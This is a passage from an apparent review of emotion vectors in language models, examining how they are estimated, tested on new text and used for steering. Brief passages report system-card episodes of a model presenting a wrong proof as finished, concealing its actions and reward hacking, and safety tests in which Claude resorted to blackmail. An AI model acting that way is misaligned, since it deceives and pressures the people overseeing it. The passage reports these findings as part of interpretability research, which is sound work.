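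*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on a consumer graphics card. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote 1,000 stories per emotion. At all 11 layers tested, the first component separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and accounted for 32 to 39% of the variance. The paper interprets the second component as "disposition" rather than arousal, because it runs from words like "stubborn" and "vindictive" to "serene" and "nostalgic".

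The disposition and arousal readings may overlap. In Hollowell's analysis of Gemma 2 27B, "serene" and "nostalgic" are also at the low end of the component he calls arousal, while "outraged" and "indignant" are near the high end. A vindictive person is usually more agitated than a serene one. Without a measured correlation, it is hard to say how much the disposition axis differs from arousal.

The results for synonyms match more clearly. *Gemotions*, the data and model card for the Gemma 4 31B project, gives cosines of 0.974 for "afraid" and "scared" and 0.946 for "happy" and "joyful", compared with 0.987 and 0.977 in Hollowell's replication. The two projects used different models and story writers, so a peculiarity of Claude's prose can't fully explain the agreement.

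Valence was the first component throughout Gemma 4 31B, but in Gemma 4 E4B the first component no longer reflected valence after layer 16. The models differ in size, but the 31B vectors also came from more than a hundred times as many stories per emotion. Recomputing the 31B vectors from random sets of nine stories per emotion would show how much of the difference the sample size explains.

### Why good geometry does not validate each vector

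The valence axis is much easier to estimate than an emotion vector because it uses every story in the corpus. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the axis is estimated from 1,539 stories and each vector from nine.

The difference in precision can be calculated. Suppose that $r$ is 36, the true vectors have length 1, and valence accounts for 27% of the variance among them, as in Claude. Then a pleasant emotion typically lies about 0.52 to one side of the centre and an unpleasant one 0.52 to the other. The gap of 1.04 has a squared length of 1.08. If half the emotions are pleasant, each side has about 770 stories, and the squared error of the difference between the two averages is

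$$\frac{36}{770} + \frac{36}{770} = 0.094$$

The estimated valence axis therefore has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.094/1.08}$, or 0.96, with the true axis. A single estimated emotion vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with its true vector.

A noisy vector can still have nearly the right position on the valence axis. If the error from nine stories is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, its standard deviation in each direction is 0.063, which is small compared with the typical distance of 0.52 from the centre. The positions of 171 vectors on this axis could therefore correlate with human valence ratings almost as well as those of perfect vectors, even if each vector were 63 degrees away from the true one.

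The calculation shows that valence correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 aren't enough to tell whether the vectors from Apertus and Gemma 4 E4B are this noisy. The vectors may be less noisy, because their $r$ could be far below 36.

The same gap exists when there is plenty of data. In both Claude and Gemma 2 27B, the first two components account for about 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors. Most of the difference between fear and disgust, for example, must be in the other 60%, which correlations with valence and arousal don't measure. If a researcher mixed up the files for two emotions with identical ratings, each emotion would get the other's vector and neither correlation would change.

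Cosines between emotions are a stricter check, because they use all the directions. A "scared" vector that was mostly noise could not have a cosine of 0.97 with an "afraid" vector estimated from separate stories. But high cosines between synonyms could also come from a shared confound, such as racing hearts and trembling hands in every story about fear.

### Separate vectors for two speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues give the clearest evidence that two sets of vectors can share a geometry but point in different directions. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly assigned emotion for each speaker. They then computed four vectors per emotion. Two came from the person's turns, one for the person's emotion and one for the assistant's, and two came from the assistant's turns in the same way.

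The vector for the human's emotion on the human's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. Both represent the emotion of whoever is speaking. The two vectors for the other speaker's emotion were also very similar, but they were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the current speaker's emotion. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

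Yet the two kinds of vector had similar geometry. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of the 171 emotion vectors within each set. The resulting tables closely matched each other and the table for the original story vectors.

This is possible because rotating a whole set of vectors doesn't change the cosines between them. In two dimensions, let "afraid" be (2, 0), "nervous" (2, 1) and "happy" (−2, 0). A quarter turn changes them to (0, 2), (−1, 2) and (0, −2). Each vector is now at right angles to its original, but the lengths and the cosines among the three emotions are the same. The principal components rotate with the vectors, so the correlations with human ratings would not change either.

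The two "afraid" vectors have very different uses for monitoring a chat assistant. The present-speaker vector is active when the text being written expresses fear, and the other-speaker vector is active when the other party is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the other-speaker vectors also contain some information about how the present speaker might react. If so, the other-speaker "afraid" vector could partly encode a reassuring reply, and its relations to the other 170 emotions would not reveal this.

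The story vectors were closer to those for the present speaker. On new prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, the activations of the two sets shared 66% of their variance on average. This is better evidence than matching geometry because it compares the vectors for each emotion directly. Replacing stories with dialogues therefore changed about a third of the variance in the scores.

### How a vector changes with its comparison set

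A difference in means depends equally on both averages. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a contrast between opposites from a contrast between presence and absence:

$$\delta_{\text{bi}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \delta_{\text{uni}} = \mu_+ - \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the average activation for the target, such as positive sentiment, $\mu_-$ the average for its opposite, and $\mu_0$ the average for text without the attribute. Subtracting one vector from the other gives

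$$\delta_{\text{uni}} - \delta_{\text{bi}} = \mu_- - \mu_0$$

Suppose a researcher computes one vector by comparing "afraid" stories with calm stories, and another by comparing the same "afraid" stories with neutral ones. Collecting more "afraid" stories won't change the difference between the two vectors, because the "afraid" average cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

In the two-dimensional example, the "afraid" stories average (3, 3) and the "calm" stories average (1, 3). Suppose neutral stories average (1, 2) and "sad" stories average (3, 1). The table shows the "afraid" vector for each comparison set, along with the scores of an average "afraid" story and an average "sad" story.

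| Comparison set | "Afraid" vector | Score of "afraid" story | Score of "sad" story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | (2, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Neutral | (2, 1) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Afraid, calm and sad together | (0.67, 0.67) | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Sad | (0, 2) | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The vector computed against calm stories can't distinguish fear from sadness. Another was computed against sad stories, and the two are at right angles. All four vectors are correct answers to different questions, and readers can't tell from the label "afraid" which question the researcher asked.

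Anthropic compares each emotion with the average over all 171. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* notes that subtracting an overall mean reduces the influence of general biases in the model. Subtracting the mean also makes each vector depend on what else the dataset contains. Hong labels 68 of the 171 emotions as positive and 103 as negative. If positive emotions had a valence of 1 and negative ones −1, the average would be about −0.2, and the "afraid" vector would have a valence component of −0.8. If only 34 of the 171 were positive, the average would be −0.6, and the same "afraid" stories would give a vector with a valence component of −0.4.

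Cosines between emotions also depend on the comparison set. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987 in Hollowell's replication because he measured both from the average over all emotions. If he had measured them from the average of just those two, their cosine would be exactly −1.

The correlations with human ratings of valence and arousal, however, would be exactly the same after the change, as long as nobody rescales the vectors first. Switching to a different comparison set adds the same vector to all 171 emotion vectors, and principal component analysis removes that shared vector because it first subtracts their average.

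The choice between neutral dialogues and emotional stories as the comparison set still matters when the set is large. Two large random samples of neutral dialogues will have nearly the same average, so it hardly matters which one a researcher uses, but a large sample of emotional stories will have a different average because it comes from a different population.

For a claim about one emotion, the most relevant comparison is usually with similar emotions. Subtracting "sad" or "disgusted" stories removes most of the unpleasantness from an "afraid" vector and leaves more of what distinguishes fear. But the resulting vector is shorter and has just as much noise, so estimating it equally well takes more stories.

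The effect of this choice depends on how different the comparison sets are. Hong's small version had 30 emotions and the full version 171. If each subtracted the average over its own emotions, a cosine of 0.95 means the change of list made little difference. But both lists were broad mixtures of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so this is little evidence of what would happen if the comparison set were neutral text or a single similar emotion.

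## Tests on new text: does the vector respond to one emotion?

When researchers name a vector after an emotion, they are predicting how it will respond to text that wasn't used to compute it. For an "afraid" vector, all kinds of text that express fear should score high, whether or not they mention trembling, and text that is only unpleasant or tense should score lower. Anthropic's researchers tested such predictions in four ways on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test rules out some explanations for a high score but not others.

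### Four tests and what they exclude

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model over large public collections of documents and chats with AI assistants, and found that the passages where each vector was most active illustrated the corresponding emotion. None of this text came from the story corpus, so the vectors can't depend entirely on plots or phrases peculiar to Claude's stories.

They also checked which words each vector favours. After its last layer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a possible continuation of the text. It does this by multiplying the activation by a fixed direction for each token, and these directions together form the output matrix. Researchers can apply the matrix to an emotion vector as if the vector were an activation:

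$$\text{score}_w = u_w\cdot v_e$$

where $u_w$ is the direction for token $w$. The five highest-scoring tokens for "desperate" were "desperate", "desper", "urgent", "bankrupt" and "urg". The prompt banned the word "desperate" from the stories, so the vector can hardly have picked it up there.

The word lists are less useful for separating similar emotions. The top tokens for "afraid" are "panic", "trem", "terror", "paran" and "Terror", but "panicked", "terrified" and "paranoid" are separate emotions on Anthropic's list. The top three for "happy" are "excited", "excitement" and "exciting", and "excited" is also on the list. "Trem", which also appears for "nervous", and "stamm", which appears for "surprised", probably begin "tremble" and "stammer", the kind of body language the prompt asked for.

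Hollowell got similar but noisier lists from Gemma 2 27B. His top five tokens for "afraid" are all spellings of "panic" or "paranoia". At layer 24, just after the vectors became readable in this way, the median emotion word ranked only about 3,900th among 256,000 tokens for its own vector. These ranks may understate the match, because he computed them with a normalisation step that made several of the word lists worse. Still, a table showing five words for each of twelve emotions can make the typical vector look much tidier than it is.

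For the third test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages from a user, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. In the one for "guilty", the user forgot their mother's birthday. They measured the cosine between each emotion vector and the model's activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. A vector tended to have a higher cosine with the message written for its emotion than with the other messages.

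Valence alone couldn't produce this pattern, since it would not separate the message about the forgotten birthday from the one about a dead dog. Vocabulary could explain some of it, because the messages use emotional language even though they don't name the emotion. The one for "loving" contains the word "grateful", and the one for "angry" ends with the user wanting to scream.

The test also has only twelve scenarios. Even if every vector had scored highest on its own scenario, the 95% interval for the success rate on other scenarios of this kind would extend down to about 74%. With one scenario per emotion, the test can't measure how often any single vector fails. The twelve emotions are also fairly distinct. A harder test would be whether the break-in scores higher on "afraid" than on "panicked" or "worried".

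The fourth test controls much better for vocabulary. The researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changes, such as the dose of Tylenol a user has taken for back pain. In a related experiment, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and wants help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the prompts differ by only one digit.

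Differences in topic, style or length can't explain this result. But the larger dose is also more dangerous, urgent and unpleasant, so a vector for any of these would have risen too. A test of fear in particular would also need to vary numbers that make a situation worse but not more frightening, such as how many of their mother's birthdays the user has forgotten.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors respond to more than the presence of emotional words. In early layers, an emotion's vector was equally active at the emotion word whether the user reported feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the activation had dropped to nearly zero when the user reported not feeling it. In 16 other prompts, two people had different emotions, and when the text later referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. An average of static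 word embeddings could not produce either result.

### The "loving" and "surprised" vectors

The "loving" vector was active in all twelve scenarios, including the break-in and the job interview. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. At the colon, the model may already represent the tone of its reply. In a separate experiment with eight prompts, scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with scores on the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

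In those eight prompts, too, "loving" always rose between the user's message and the colon. One user had to write a boring report on quarterly sales, and another had just learned that honey never spoils. Neither message calls for much tenderness. The model may prepare a warm reply to everyone, or part of the vector may respond to the start of an assistant's turn regardless of the reply's tone. Measuring "loving" before replies with no warmth, such as a single line of code, would help distinguish these explanations.

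If the colon mostly reflects the coming reply, the scenario test is also harder to interpret. A high "sad" score after the message about the dog could reflect the user's grief, a sad reply the model is about to write, or both.

The "surprised" vector, which spiked when the model detected that a contract was missing, may respond to any violated assumption. It activated most strongly on phrases such as "However", "I don't see" and "There's no file". Hollowell found something similar in Gemma 2 27B, where most of the passages that activated "surprised" and "desperate" most strongly had no relevant emotional content. The vectors often activated on words such as "don't", "didn't" and "couldn't", and a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both emotions.

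These results come from different models, but together they suggest that a "surprised" vector may respond partly to negation. Researchers could check this with sentences that express surprise without negation ("You're home early!") and sentences that contain negation without surprise ("The library doesn't open on Sundays").

### Why the strongest activations can mislead

The highest-scoring passages show which text a vector responds to most strongly, but not how often it gives low scores to text that expresses the emotion, or how it scores most other text.

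Suppose 10,000 of a million passages express fear. A thousand of these mention a racing heart and score around 10 on the "afraid" vector. The other 9,000 score no higher than ordinary text, which averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. The twenty strongest activations will all be in passages that express fear, so a researcher who checks only those twenty won't see that the vector misses 90% of the passages that express fear. If we pick one passage that expresses fear and one that doesn't at random, the first will score higher only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

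The real vectors may have a milder form of this problem. Hollowell scored 25.1 million tokens of natural text and collected the 20 strongest passages for each emotion. Only 72 different tokens filled the 320 places for the 16 vectors related to fear. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell writes that the fear family behaves here like "a single racing-heart detector". Eight of ten vectors related to joy had the very same token at the top.

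The token with the strongest activation was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the" for 90 of the 171 emotions. Many of the numbers came from chat logs in which placeholders like "NAME_1" replace people's names. In a comparison with random directions, emotion vectors peaked on such tokens 51.5% of the time and random directions 66% of the time, so part of the effect comes simply from looking at extreme values. The emotion's own word appeared in 148 of the 3,420 top documents, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine of them.

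A vector can have the right content even if it peaks on the wrong word. Hollowell cites earlier evidence that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation marks and names. He judges that the surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, and concludes that the vectors detect emotional passages but their peaks often fall in the wrong place within them.

He also compared each vector's activation on its own source stories with its activation on natural text. Activation was higher on the stories for every emotion, by 1.01 to 3.86 standard deviations (median 2.08). Hollowell treats this as a check of scale, not as independent evidence of meaning, because the vectors came from these stories. Part of the gap could also reflect the kind of text, since the stories are fiction and the natural text comes from chats and patents.

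### Detection rates on labelled text

Measuring how often a vector is right requires labelled texts chosen without looking at the scores. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a large comparison of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, covering 500 concepts with 144 training texts and about 72 evaluation texts each. The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.942, meaning that a text with the concept outscored one without it in about 94% of pairs. Two methods that train a vector did about equally well, while sparse autoencoders did much worse, at 0.695.

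A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. That seems to leave little for the activations to add, but the gap widened when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive texts found:

| Method | F1, half the texts positive | F1, about 1% positive |
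|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.90–0.93 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Word counts | 0.88–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |

The ranges cover four combinations of model and layer. Choosing thresholds to maximise F1 helped both methods, but the difference in means clearly contains information that word counts lack.

These results may not carry over to emotions. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder latents, and they say these labels are often about particular tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. One of OpenAI's models wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a vector could gain accuracy by detecting differences between the two models' writing.

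The tests included hard negatives to guard against shallow matching. These were texts that resembled positive ones but lacked the concept, and each used a related word in a different sense. For sadness, a hard negative might describe a blue wall. This would detect a vector that responds to the word "blue", but not one that responds equally to sadness, guilt and fear.

Khan and colleagues' later results concern emotions themselves. Their cleaned vectors had average AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.891 on labelled Reddit comments. Each test compared one emotion with seven others, which is much closer to a test of specificity than comparing emotional comments with neutral ones.

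Valence alone could still have achieved a good part of this. Four of the eight emotions are positive and four negative. Suppose the "joy" vector measured nothing but valence, and did so perfectly. It would rank joyful comments above all comments from the four negative emotions and do no better than chance against the other three positive ones. With equal numbers of comments per emotion, its AUROC would be

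$$\frac{4\times 1 + 3\times 0.5}{7} = 0.79$$

The observed values are higher, so the vectors seem to distinguish emotions of the same valence. By the same formula, if the vectors separated positive from negative emotions perfectly, an overall AUROC of 0.883 to 0.891 would imply an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.75 for emotions of the same valence. If they sometimes confused positive and negative emotions, the true figure would be higher. Reporting the AUROC for each pair of emotions would show directly how well the vectors distinguish emotions of the same valence.

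The vectors were estimated from Reddit text and tested on Reddit comments, so any confound in how Redditors express an emotion would also raise the test scores. Khan and colleagues also scored 490 texts from a second collection, EmpatheticDialogues, but they used those scores to help choose a layer, which makes them weaker independent evidence.

### Using similar emotions as hard negatives

A stronger test of an "afraid" vector would compare frightened texts with others that match them in everything except the fear. The researcher could start with one situation, a climber on a loose ledge, and vary the rest:

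| Text | Expected "afraid" score | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The climber is frightened | High | The vector misses an obvious case |
| The climber is furious with a partner | Low | It responds to unpleasantness or intensity |
| The climber is calm | Low | It responds to danger |
| A child dreads a school play, with no trembling or racing heart | High | It depends on danger or on bodily signs |

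The angry and frightened versions should be equally unpleasant and equally intense. Otherwise, a difference in their scores could come from valence or arousal. Matching them takes care because emotion and valence are closely linked in real text. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) used tweets that had both an emotion label and a separate valence rating. The average valence for each emotion in the training tweets explained 73% of the variance in valence among new English tweets, 63% in Spanish and 58% in Arabic.

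The remaining 27% in English is enough to make matching possible, because the standard deviation of valence within one emotion is still about half that among all the tweets. A researcher can therefore compare mildly unpleasant angry texts with mildly unpleasant frightened ones, instead of comparing rage with unease.

People who don't know the intended emotion should label the texts, and the researcher should keep only the texts on which most labelers agree. If readers can't sort texts into "afraid" and "scared", those texts can't show that a vector distinguishes the two. All versions should be about the same length and come from the same writers, preferably not from the model that wrote the source stories. The researcher should choose the layer and token position before seeing any scores.

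The simplest measure is the share of matched pairs in which the frightened version scores higher. With 100 independent pairs and a share of 75%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The vector should do better on the same pairs than a word-count classifier, a vector for valence alone and the vectors for similar emotions. If the "angry" vector picks out the frightened climber as well as the "afraid" vector does, the result is weak evidence that the "afraid" vector responds to fear in particular.

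A fear monitor that also responds to similar emotions can raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose that out of 10,000 chatbot replies, 100 express fear, 400 express anger or sadness, and 9,500 are neutral. The monitor flags 90 of the replies that express fear, but also half of the angry and sad ones and 1% of the neutral ones. That makes 295 false alarms, so 23% of all alarms are correct. A developer who had tested the monitor only against neutral text would have expected 48%, by assuming the 1% rate applied to all 9,900 replies that don't express fear.

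### A classifier that passed its own test

Good results on held-out text mean little if that text shares the peculiarities of the training data. Sofroniew and colleagues report a failure of this kind. Their emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, so they looked for a different signal that would reflect a character's emotional state throughout a dialogue, even when the character isn't expressing it.

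The researchers generated dialogues under five conditions. Each dialogue had a preamble describing a character's emotional state, and the conditions differed in how that state related to what the character said. The researchers then extracted activations from the character's turns and trained a logistic classifier to identify the emotion from 15 options. They tested the classifier on a held-out 10% of the data. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067.

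| Condition | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 0.713 |
| Emotion hidden | 0.760 |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Emotion unexpressed, character writes a story | 0.760 |
| Emotion unexpressed, character discusses others | 0.826 |

Even the lowest accuracy is almost six times the chance level. But when the researchers applied the classifier's vectors to natural documents, the activations were very weak, and the passages with the strongest activations had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the classifier may have overfitted to idiosyncratic patterns in the training data. If the model does keep a lasting representation of a character's emotion, they think it is probably nonlinear or implicit in the information that the model stores for earlier text and retrieves through attention.

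Overfitting usually shows up as poor accuracy on held-out examples, which did not happen here. The held-out dialogues came from the same prompts, so they would also have contained any pattern that the writer model associated with an emotion. If the preambles were still in the context when the researchers recorded activations, the classifier could also have learned to detect the preamble's description of the emotion. Natural documents have no such preamble.

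The classifier was more accurate when the character discussed other people than when the character expressed the emotion openly. This is a little suspicious, because one would expect the opposite from a vector for the character's own feelings, unless the dialogues about other people contained additional clues.

The test on natural documents isn't conclusive either. A classifier for unexpressed emotion should sometimes respond strongly to passages that show no emotion, so such responses are weaker evidence against it than against an ordinary emotion vector. Its weak activations are better evidence of failure. Judged by content, Hollowell's "surprised" and "desperate" vectors for Gemma would also fail, because most of the passages that activated them most strongly lacked the relevant emotion. A more informative test would run both kinds of vector on new dialogues by human writers, with the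 characters' hidden emotions recorded separately.

### Emotions or situations?

A vector could pass all these tests and still not match one of the model's own categories. Researchers choose a list of human emotion words, and a difference in means produces one vector for each word, whatever categories the model has.

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may be projections of a different structure onto emotion words. On this view, the model represents features of situations, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so stories about desperation share a situation as well as a feeling. A vector computed from these stories would be active whenever options run out. Measuring activity along the emotion vectors would not detect any feature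 orthogonal to all of them.

There is room for a good deal of such structure, because subtracting the overall mean leaves 171 vectors that span at most 170 of the 4,608 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B. Peiris also cites Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code had cosines of only about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors. Each of those vectors therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, although all 171 together could account for more.

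Most of Peiris's evidence concerns the model's behaviour in episodes from the same system card. In one, the model tries to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rises while the model is stuck and falls when it settles on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rise as it presents a final proof that is wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction anomalous here because the model has achieved nothing, whereas a representation of the situation would only reflect that the work is finished.

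This is weak evidence against an emotion concept. A character can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so a useful concept of satisfaction would follow how things seem to the character, not whether the proof is valid. Both hypotheses fit the episode. Peiris acknowledges that they make the same predictions for most of the published experiments and proposes ways to separate them. One is to run the emotion vectors on episodes in which the model concealed its actions, which Anthropic had analysed with sparse autoencoder features and with generated descriptions of the activations. If the features were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, the important structure would lie outside the emotion vectors. Another is to check whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does.

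Sofroniew and colleagues make a narrower claim about what the vectors represent than the one Peiris mainly attacks. They say that a vector encodes the broad concept of an emotion, which includes situations likely to provoke the emotion as well as open expressions of it and references to someone who has it. Their further claim, that these representations drive behaviour, depends on causal tests.

The detection results suggest that the vectors respond to both situations and feelings. The user who took 8,000 mg of Tylenol feels great, so the "terrified" vector must be responding to the danger or to the alarm that the assistant's reply will express. The prompts about two people with different emotions include each person's emotion but hardly any situation, yet the matching vector becomes active when that person is mentioned again. Situations alone can't easily explain that, unless the emotion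 word itself evokes a typical situation.

A direct test would vary the two separately. Writers could put characters in situations with few or many options and have them react either desperately or calmly. Suppose the average "desperate" scores were:

| | Desperate reaction | Calm reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Few options | 4 | 3 |
| Many options | 2 | 1 |

Removing the character's options raises the score by 2, while changing the reaction from calm to desperate raises it by only 1. This vector would mostly represent the situation, and "few options left" would be a better name for it. The shared topics in Anthropic's corpus partly control for the situation, but a desperate tenant with an eviction notice may well have fewer options than a calm one. The list of emotions also includes "trapped", "stuck" and "safe", which can describe situations as well as feelings.

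*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's consistent, discrete emotion representations are hard to reconcile with neuroscience findings that human emotions have variable neural signatures. But the consistency may come partly from the method, because averaging the stories gives one direction per emotion word however much the stories differ. Computing separate "afraid" vectors from stories about fear of illness and fear of humiliation, then testing each on the other kind of story, would show how much variation the average hides.

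## Steering and ablation compared with controls

If adding an "afraid" vector to a model's activations changes its output, the effect could come from whatever in the vector is particular to fear, or from the unpleasantness, intensity, sampling noise and any story confounds that the vector also contains. Ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector, has the same problem because it removes all these components together. To find out which component matters, researchers need controls, which are equally large interventions that share some of the components but not others.

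### The preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their vectors influence which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping with fraud, and asked the model which of two it would rather do, using every pair in both orders for a total of 4,032 questions. For each question, they compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. They used these comparisons to compute an Elo score for each activity. The Elo scores ranged from 521 for providing instructions for a mass casualty attack to 2,885 for openly admitting uncertainty.

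They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with Elo, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74.

For the steering test, the researchers divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added a vector to the words describing one group, left the other group alone, and repeated the comparisons. The added vector was half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against an unsteered one would win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

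They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference. The correlation between these two measures was 0.85, and it was 0.87 in the base model, before its training as an assistant.

This is good evidence that the vectors contain something the model uses when it chooses. The correlation is less impressive than it looks. With 35 vectors, its 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.92. The researchers also selected vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get. With half the spread and the same scatter, the correlation would have been about 0.63.

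### How one valence axis could produce the result

Suppose every emotion vector consists of a shared valence direction $u$, of length 1, and a remainder:

$$v_e = a_e\,u + s_e$$

The number $a_e$ is positive for pleasant emotions and negative for unpleasant ones, and $s_e$ contains everything else, including whatever distinguishes hostility from disgust. Suppose also that the model's preferences depend only on $u$. Steering with $v_e$ then changes Elo in proportion to $a_e$, and $s_e$ has no effect.

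The correlations with preference follow $a_e$ too. The score of activity $i$ on the vector is

$$x_i\cdot v_e = a_e\,(x_i\cdot u) + x_i\cdot s_e$$

Let the activities' positions along $u$ have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with Elo at 0.8. Let the second term have a standard deviation of 0.5 and be unrelated to both. The correlation between the emotion score and Elo is then $0.8\,a_e/\sqrt{a_e^2 + 0.25}$. If one unit of valence is worth 250 Elo points, five imaginary vectors give:

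| Vector | Valence component | Correlation with preference | Effect of steering on Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 1.0 | 0.72 | +250 |
| Content | 0.5 | 0.57 | +125 |
| Surprised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bored | −0.5 | −0.57 | −125 |
| Hostile | −1.0 | −0.72 | −250 |

The last two columns correlate at 0.98, although nothing specific to bliss or hostility has any effect. A little noise would lower the correlation to the observed 0.85.

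In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence largely mediates the link between emotion vectors and preference. They had Claude rate the valence and arousal of all 171 emotion words, and found that a vector's correlation with preference itself correlated at 0.76 with the word's valence rating. Valence therefore accounts for about 58% of the variance in the vectors' correlations with preference. Arousal explains some of the rest, since vectors for calmer emotions tended to go with preferred activities, and some is noise. The specific emotions may explain little beyond that. The analysis covers the correlations but not the steering effects, so it would help to correlate the 35 Elo changes with valence as well.

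### Controls with equal valence

A more direct test is to steer with another emotion of the same valence. If steering with "disgusted" lowered Elo by 280 points, where "hostile" lowered it by 303, the experiment would support naming the "hostile" vector "unpleasant" much more than it would support the original name.

Two emotions that people rate as equally unpleasant can still have steering vectors with different valence components $a_e$. Researchers usually scale vectors to a common length before steering, which leaves a smaller share of valence in a vector with a large remainder $s_e$. They should therefore match emotions on $a_e$ after scaling, and do the same for arousal. Another option is to steer with $a_e u$ and $s_e$ separately. If steering with $s_e$ alone changes nothing, valence explains the effect of the full vector.

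Average Elo can also hide differences between the effects of emotion vectors. Hostility should make comforting someone less attractive, while fear should make risky tasks less attractive. Suppose "hostile" lowered social activities by 400 points and risky ones by 200, while "afraid" lowered social activities by 200 and risky ones by 400. Both would lower average Elo by 300, and only the pattern across activities would distinguish them.

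Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering changed how often Claude misbehaved in safety tests. Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, which a simple valence effect can't explain.

### Controls with random directions

Steering with random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. The appendix material on the preference experiment covers other steering strengths and layers, but not random vectors. General disruption can't explain the whole result, because it would not raise Elo with one vector and lower it with another, but it could shift the baseline for both. If a random vector lowered Elo by 50, the effect due to the emotion vector's content would be +262 for "blissful" and −253 for "hostile".

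The steered model's descriptions give some reason to worry that steering disrupted its reading of the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people of their savings. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, its answer was about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud or elderly people. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the input. So part of the 212 points may have come from the model failing to recognize which activity it was rating.

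The experiments at other layers show that a vector can predict a preference without influencing it. The correlations between activation and preference were about the same at all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A correlation measured at a late layer would have been weak evidence of what the model uses there.

### Effects on emotion words

If a vector is named correctly, steering with it should most directly affect the model's use of emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model "How does he feel?", began its answer with "He feels", and steered with each of 12 vectors. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely.

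Part of the second result is automatic, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. If steering raises "afraid" from 1% to 31%, the combined probability of all other words must fall from 99% to 69%, even if the vector has nothing to do with them. Comparing close alternatives, such as "afraid" and "worried", would be more informative.

The sampled answers show why comparisons with close alternatives matter. Only five of the 12 named the emotion of the vector used in their opening sentence. With the "afraid" vector, the man felt "trapped and desperate", and with "loving" he felt "happy and proud". All four words are separate emotions on Anthropic's list.

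When the model completed "I feel" as the assistant, the effects spread to words of the same valence. The "desperate" vector raised "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous", and the "loving" vector raised "happy", "proud" and "inspired". But the average change over all non-matching words was close to zero, presumably because words of the opposite valence became less likely. This average can therefore make a vector look specific to one emotion even when it has a strong valence effect.

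A third prompt tested whether the vectors contain plots from the stories. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model replied that the conversation had only just begun, much as it did without steering, and didn't invent evictions or hidden letters. But the emotions hardly showed in these replies either, so the prompt was probably a poor test of anything in the vectors.

Steering was more useful for distinguishing the vectors for the present speaker's emotion from those for the other speaker's emotion, which have nearly the same geometry. In reply to "Hi, Claude.", steering with the present-speaker "afraid" vector produced a frightened plea for help, while the other-speaker "afraid" vector produced reassurance that the user was safe. The cosines within each set could not reveal this difference in function. However, each published example is a single answer, and several of the other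 examples make little sense.

### Steering sentiment in two Qwen models

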